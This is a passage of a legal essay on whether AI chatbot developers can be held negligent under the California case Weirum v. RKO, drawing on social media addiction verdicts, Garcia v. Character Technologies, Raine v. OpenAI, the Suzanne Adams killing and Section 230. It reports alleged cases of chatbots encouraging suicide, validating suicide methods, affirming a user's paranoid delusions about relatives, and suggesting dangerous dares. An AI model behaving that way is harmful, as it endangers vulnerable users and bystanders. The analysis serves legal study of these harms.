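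A young woman known in court as K.G.M. was the first of the social media claimants to reach a jury. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl refused to end K.G.M.'s case before trial. Meta relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court recognized that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be expressive. Kuhl replied that features such as endless scrolling affected users regardless of what they saw. K.G.M. had testified that such features harmed her, and an expert supported her. The jury therefore had to decide whether design or content had caused her injuries.

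On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Good Morning America reported that jurors sided with K.G.M. 10 to 2 on every question and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube.

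On 9 June, Kuhl rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July. A second test trial in Los Angeles did not get past jury selection. Snap settled with two claimants in November 2026 (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Alphabet, Meta and TikTok had already settled, according to CBS News (*Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

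The verdict shows that a jury will hold a technology company liable for careless design, but juries do not decide what the First Amendment protects. The appeal could matter more for AI cases, because a published Court of Appeal opinion on the line between design and content would bind trial judges throughout California.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All these cases involved songs, films or posts that people made. A claimant against an AI developer can make the more basic argument that a chatbot's output is not speech in the constitutional sense.

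*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this argument in a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, mainly one modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn and told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. In their last exchange, the chatbot asked him to come home to it, and he died by suicide moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024.

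In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. Character Technologies had compared its chatbots to video games and other protected media. Conway thought the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech, and at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that they were. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, although Kuhl had refused to allow such claims for social media.

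Conway left open whether AI output is speech, though people often describe this order as a ruling that it is not. She never had to return to the question, because Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. The issue has since come up in the suit over the Florida State University shooting, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

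The law professor Peter Salib makes the fullest case against protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that protected speech needs a speaker who has rights and is communicating something. An AI system has no constitutional rights. Its developer built it to produce almost any statement, including many that no one at the company has thought of or would endorse, so the output is no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents'. The output is not the user's speech either. Salib accepts that restricting output may make it harder for people to listen and speak, but he would give those interests weaker protection.

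FIRE, a free-speech organization that filed a brief in *Garcia*, replies that people make expressive choices when they design and prompt these systems, and that the First Amendment also protects the right to receive ideas. Barthold (2026), writing for the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech and not conduct. He thinks treating it as speech leads to a better legal regime than letting the government decide what AI may tell people.

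Salib is persuasive about many individual answers, which no human has written or read before the user sees them, but less so about the system as a whole, since developers train models to take a particular tone and refuse particular requests. The right to receive ideas is probably the best reason for protection, because a reader can learn from a text whoever or whatever produced it, but it helps a developer less when the text urges a reader to hurt someone. Barthold's worry about government control applies more strongly to a law that bans certain answers than to compensation for a particular death, although a large enough award could make developers suppress the same answers.

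*Weirum*'s rule about creating a risk requires that the encouragement was the developer's own act. The more the developer insists that the output is its own expression, the harder it is to deny this.

### When *Weirum* is needed

If a court decides that the output is speech, the developer will argue that the claimant must prove incitement. That would be close to impossible in most cases, because usually no one at the company knew about the conversation, let alone intended a crime, and it is doubtful that the law would attribute an intention to the model. The claimant could rely on *Weirum*, where KHJ was liable without any such intention. A chatbot's reply also differs from a song in the ways the *McCollum* court thought important. It goes to one person, responds to what he has just written, and may tell him what to do next.

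The developer's best reply is that chatbot conversations contain advice, fiction and opinion, whereas KHJ's bulletins expressed hardly any ideas. If developers were liable for every foreseeable reaction, they might stop their chatbots from discussing suicide or violence even with people who needed to talk about them. Developers can also cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court protected violent video games even though they are interactive. A claimant should therefore ask for a narrow rule that covers only output urging a particular user toward a specific dangerous act. The case would still differ from *Weirum*, because KHJ deliberately promoted the race to win listeners, while a developer gains nothing from a killing. The developer may profit from keeping users engaged, but that profit is less directly connected to the dangerous act.

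If the output is not speech, the claimant does not need Mosk's First Amendment ruling, and *Olivia N.* and *McCollum* become largely irrelevant. *Weirum* would then matter mainly for its ruling on duty. But many judges will be reluctant, as Conway was, to make a broad constitutional ruling about AI at an early stage. *Weirum* is useful to them because they can assume the output is speech and still let the claim proceed.

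## Applying the case to harm encouraged by a chatbot

The clearest recent use of *Weirum* against technology companies is Judge Kuhl's 2023 social media ruling, which concerned addictive features, not chatbots. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023), one of the main papers on chatbot liability, relies on decisions such as *Olivia N.*, *Rice* and *Winter* and does not discuss *Weirum*. It concludes that when words lead to a death, courts generally require more than negligence. *Weirum* is an exception, decided by the Supreme Court of California, OpenAI's home state.

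The law professor Jane Bambauer addressed the duty of care in *Negligent AI Speech* (2023). As Henderson and colleagues summarize her view, claims over careless speech tend to fail on duty or causation, because no one owes strangers a general duty to publish accurate information. That is a problem for someone who sues after relying on a chatbot's mistake. The lack of such a duty matters less under *Weirum*, because KHJ was held liable for prompting its listeners to race, not for getting a fact wrong.

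Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is closer to Mosk's reasoning. It defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability because negligence covers every activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. It argues from general principles, so a claimant can cite it alongside *Weirum* but not as an endorsement of the case. Lawyers may already have applied *Weirum* to chatbots in briefs that attracted no attention, so calling the argument new would first require a search of the court files.

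### Three invented cases

In the first case, a developer promotes its chatbot with a game. The chatbot offers $25 to the first user who drives to a certain theater and tells the players how close their rivals are. One player hits a pedestrian.

In the second, a chatbot spends several weeks agreeing with a user that his sister is plotting to poison him, and he stabs her. In the third, a user asks how quickly a common sleeping pill works. The chatbot answers accurately, and he uses the information to drug and rob his roommate.

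| | The race | The delusion | The sleeping pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was hurt? | A pedestrian | The user's sister | The user's roommate |
| What did the developer do? | Designed a game that rewarded fast driving | Released a chatbot that kept affirming a delusion | Released a chatbot that answered an ordinary question |
| What could it foresee? | Speeding and crashes | Violence by a few deluded users | Occasional misuse of facts, with no sign of it here |
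| Was the user's act careless or deliberate? | Careless | Deliberate, though illness may have distorted it | Deliberate |
| What safer design existed? | A game without driving | Training and monitoring to stop the chatbot affirming such beliefs | Little, short of withholding the fact from everyone |

The race is *Weirum* with a chatbot in place of the disc jockey, so the pedestrian should be able to establish a duty. The case is harder if nobody at the company planned a game and the chatbot invented the race when a bored user asked for something exciting to do. Henderson and colleagues describe a similar real incident, in which a 10-year-old asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for a challenge and it suggested touching a coin to a partly inserted electrical plug.

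In that version the developer did not want a race and gained nothing from it. The pedestrian would have to show that the developer should have expected dangerous dares and filtered them out. That would be easier to show after an incident like Alexa's.

*Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022) is a useful companion to *Weirum* because it involved modern software and an injured bystander, though it concerned a feature rather than a conversation. Snapchat, a photo-sharing app, had a filter that displayed the user's speed. A motorist whose car was hit by a speeding user alleged that the company had designed the filter to encourage speeding, and Georgia's Supreme Court let the claim proceed.

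### Weeks of agreement with a delusion

The contest in Weirum gave listeners a reason to speed, though KHJ's announcers never told them to. The developer in the second case will say that the chatbot never told the user to attack anyone, but the user similarly has a reason to attack his sister, because he believes that she is poisoning him.

But the stabbing was deliberate, and *Weirum* covers only innocent or negligent reactions. Besides *Bigbee*, the sister could cite *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), which Henderson and colleagues discuss. School officials had written glowing references for an administrator, who then sexually assaulted a student at his new school. The California Supreme Court let the student sue the officials, although she had never read the references and the assault was a crime. The officials had allegedly known of earlier complaints about him,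 so the sister would still need evidence of what the developer knew or should have known.

Some of that evidence is public. Henderson and colleagues reported in 2023 that a Belgian man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and that a small percentage of the responses in researchers' tests of models had encouraged self-harm. This helps show that developers knew long conversations could harm vulnerable users. It is weaker evidence that they should have expected attacks on relatives. To show that, the sister would want internal tests or complaints about chatbots that affirmed paranoid beliefs.

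She would also need to identify a safeguard. Ramakrishnan notes that a model's protections can weaken during a conversation, which suggests testing long conversations as well as single questions. A developer that runs the chatbot on its own servers can also monitor it, correct it, suspend the user or direct him to mental health services. A hosted chatbot is therefore like KHJ's live broadcast, which the station could have changed at any time. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up that control. It is more like a record company after the record has gone on sale, although it can still be careless in deciding to publish.

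Ramakrishnan discusses a nearly identical situation, in which a chatbot affirms a psychotic user's baseless belief that his mother is conspiring to kill him, and he then kills her. He thinks her family would probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, but at considerable expense. He therefore proposes a new "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which the chatbot's plainly defective behavior would by itself be enough evidence of carelessness for a jury to consider. Mosk did not need such a doctrine, because KHJ's own announcements were evidence of what it had done.

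### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Ramakrishnan's example resembles the allegations in *First County Bank v. OpenAI*. The bank sued in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2025 on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. According to the law firm WSHB, the estate alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT materially contributed to the deaths. *Lyons v. OpenAI* is a federal suit over the same events.

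If the allegations are true, Adams died because of words addressed to someone else, as the motorist did in *Weirum*. Her death therefore fits the precedent better than most of the ChatGPT cases do. A claim for Soelberg's own death would lack this parallel, because he was the user. Adams lived in Connecticut, so the parties may first have to argue about whether California negligence law applies.

The estate's biggest problem will probably be causation. KHJ's listeners had no reason to chase Steele until the station gave them one, but a developer can argue that a deluded man's illness would have led him to violence anyway. *Weirum* does not address that argument, so the estate needs chat logs showing that Soelberg's belief grew stronger, or that his fear came to focus on his mother, as the conversations went on.

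### When the user is the one who dies

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, 16-year-old Adam Raine was both the user and the victim. Ayanian quotes the complaint's allegation that he died using a method that ChatGPT had "described and validated". His parents need *Weirum* mainly for the rule that a defendant cannot escape liability by pointing to someone's reaction when the risk of that reaction is what made its conduct careless. Because Adam was OpenAI's customer, they do not need the case to extend the company's duty to a stranger.

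In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" of it. The company said that he had evaded its safety measures, that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Those messages could persuade a jury that OpenAI took reasonable care. But they also suggest that the system had detected the danger, and his parents can ask why the conversations continued.

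Henderson and colleagues think that the more a person manipulates a system to get harmful output, the easier it is to treat that person as a superseding cause, which would relieve the developer of liability. A plaintiff could still argue, they add, that the developer was negligent in not guarding against the manipulation. A suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. Henderson and colleagues doubt that courts will readily extend that reasoning to an AI system.

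The misuse defense is much weaker against a bystander. Adams's estate can say that she did not misuse ChatGPT and that her son's breach of its terms was not her fault. OpenAI would have to argue that his conduct was unforeseeable, which is the argument KHJ lost. But a jury could assign most of the blame to him. Since a 1986 ballot measure, a negligent defendant in California has paid damages for losses such as companionship only in proportion to its share of the fault, so a win based on *Weirum* could still bring a modest award.

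Law360 reported that OpenAI argued it had no duty to warn in the Florida State University case. In doing so, OpenAI treats the claim as one of nonfeasance, or failure to act. Under *Weirum*, the plaintiffs could instead argue that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. If the chat logs do not support that argument, *Weirum* adds little.

### A single factual answer

The roommate in the sleeping-pill case should lose, because the developer did not encourage a robbery and the user's question has many innocent explanations. Ramakrishnan similarly describes a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for making this possible.

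Ramakrishnan also quotes the Restatement (Third) of Torts on businesses whose ordinary conduct some customers will abuse. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check that customers have valid driver's licenses. Some people in the AI industry would go further and excuse developers of general-purpose models from all liability for misuse. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty so that developers can insure themselves and keep offering useful services.

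The result could change if the user had already written that he wanted to rob his roommate. The same answer would then be practical help with a stated plan, and the developer could have designed the chatbot to withhold it from him without denying the information to anyone else. The case would still differ somewhat from *Weirum*, because the user had the idea first. The claimant would have to show that the answer increased the danger, which is difficult if the same fact is printed on the packet.

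### Why it matters if ChatGPT is a service

Judge Ethan Schulman is overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Because one judge is managing the cases together, a ruling on duty could affect many families. As of 1 December 2026, most of the suits alleged strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

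One of the claimants is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas unprompted and later helped Mathias schedule social media posts to appear after his death. Habib told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Because *Weirum* depends on the defendant having started the dangerous behavior, the allegation that ChatGPT raised these ideas first is more useful than the word count, which proves little by itself.

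OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would put it outside strict product liability. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly settled this question for software, and that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Even if OpenAI wins this argument, it will not defeat the families' negligence claims, since KHJ also provided a service and was still liable for negligence.

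Negligence may also suit bystanders better than product liability does. California allows bystanders to sue over defective products, but product liability often depends on what consumers expected. Ramakrishnan worries that this focus could distract jurors from the interests of everyone else. He adds that product liability may not cover a model that a developer uses internally, gives away or fails to protect from theft.

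Negligence law compensates purely emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances. *Weirum* concerned a death and did not broaden those circumstances. It is therefore less useful for suits such as those in which Tech Justice Law alleges mental health harms, or for the woman whose complaint, published by The Volokh Conspiracy, concerns defamatory reports.

### No employee wrote the words

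People at KHJ planned the contest and read out the bulletins, whereas nobody at OpenAI reads a typical reply before the user does. But in California, a developer cannot defend itself simply by saying that the chatbot acted on its own. AB 316, a 2025 law that is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, prohibits a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

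The law does not create a duty of care, and a developer can still dispute foreseeability and causation or blame someone else. It took effect in January 2026, after the deaths of Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams, so OpenAI may argue that the law does not apply to their cases.

Claimants have a good answer to this objection even without AB 316. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to treat designing and releasing a chatbot as the company's own voluntary act, even if no employee chose a particular reply. But the objection does change what claimants must prove. The Weirum family could point to the announcements, while a claimant against a developer must show that people were careless in training, testing or monitoring the system.

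### Varying replies and a vast audience

KHJ sent every listener the same message and could easily predict what they would do. A chatbot's developer cannot predict its exact replies, because they depend on the user, the conversation and some randomness, but the developer can know the model's general tendencies. If tests show that a model often agrees with paranoid users, the developer does not need to predict which user will be paranoid or what that user will believe, just as the telephone companies in *Bigbee* did not need to predict which car would leave the road.

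A better objection is that a developer with an audience as large as ChatGPT's can foresee almost any kind of harm, whatever design it chooses. Foreseeability then can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* puts ChatGPT's traffic at six billion visits a month in 2025. If one visit in 100 million contributed to a serious assault, there would be 60 such assaults a month.

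A Georgia court took this concern seriously in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about Mark Walters, a radio host. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge ruled for OpenAI. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her as saying that this argument would make a developer liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took", which would be strict liability rather than negligence.

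*Weirum* is consistent with her ruling, because Mosk required the risk to be unreasonable as well as foreseeable. A claimant should therefore concede that some harm is inevitable and argue that a specific safeguard would have prevented this one. Scale helps with that argument, because a single improvement can protect every user and a developer can see patterns across millions of conversations that no individual speaker would notice.

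Specific notice also makes the number of users less important. According to the complaint that The Volokh Conspiracy published, the claimant had reported the user to OpenAI by name. If that is true, OpenAI had a warning about one identifiable person, which is more specific than the warning Steele had when he noticed cars following him.

Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because their findings can become evidence against them. *Weirum* reduces the benefit of not investigating, since a claimant can win by showing what a reasonable developer would have anticipated. Some benefit remains, because a jury will usually find an internal report more persuasive than an expert's opinion about what the company should have known.

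### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that shields online services from liability for other people's content, could defeat a claim even if a court followed *Weirum* and found a duty. The statute would not have helped KHJ, which broadcast its own words. Henderson and colleagues think it probably does not protect a model that composes new text, either. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a US Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and so have the statute's drafters. The lawyer Jess Miers disagrees, partly because models sometimes reproduce text from their training data.

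The answer may depend on how the system works. Henderson and colleagues expect a tool that only quotes websites to receive protection, because courts have protected the extracts that search engines display. Tools that find web pages and paraphrase them are harder to classify. According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, the claimants in the Florida State University case argue that ChatGPT actively communicates with users rather than passively storing other people's information.

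The delusion case is difficult because the harmful idea came from the user. If the chatbot merely repeats his accusation in a summary, the developer can say that the user supplied the content. If it tells him he is right and suggests new evidence against his sister, it has added the part that makes the conversation dangerous. Henderson and colleagues cite *Kimzey v. Yelp*, in which the court considered whether the review site itself contributed what made the content unlawful. A claimant should therefore use the chat logs to separate what the chatbot added from what the user had already written.
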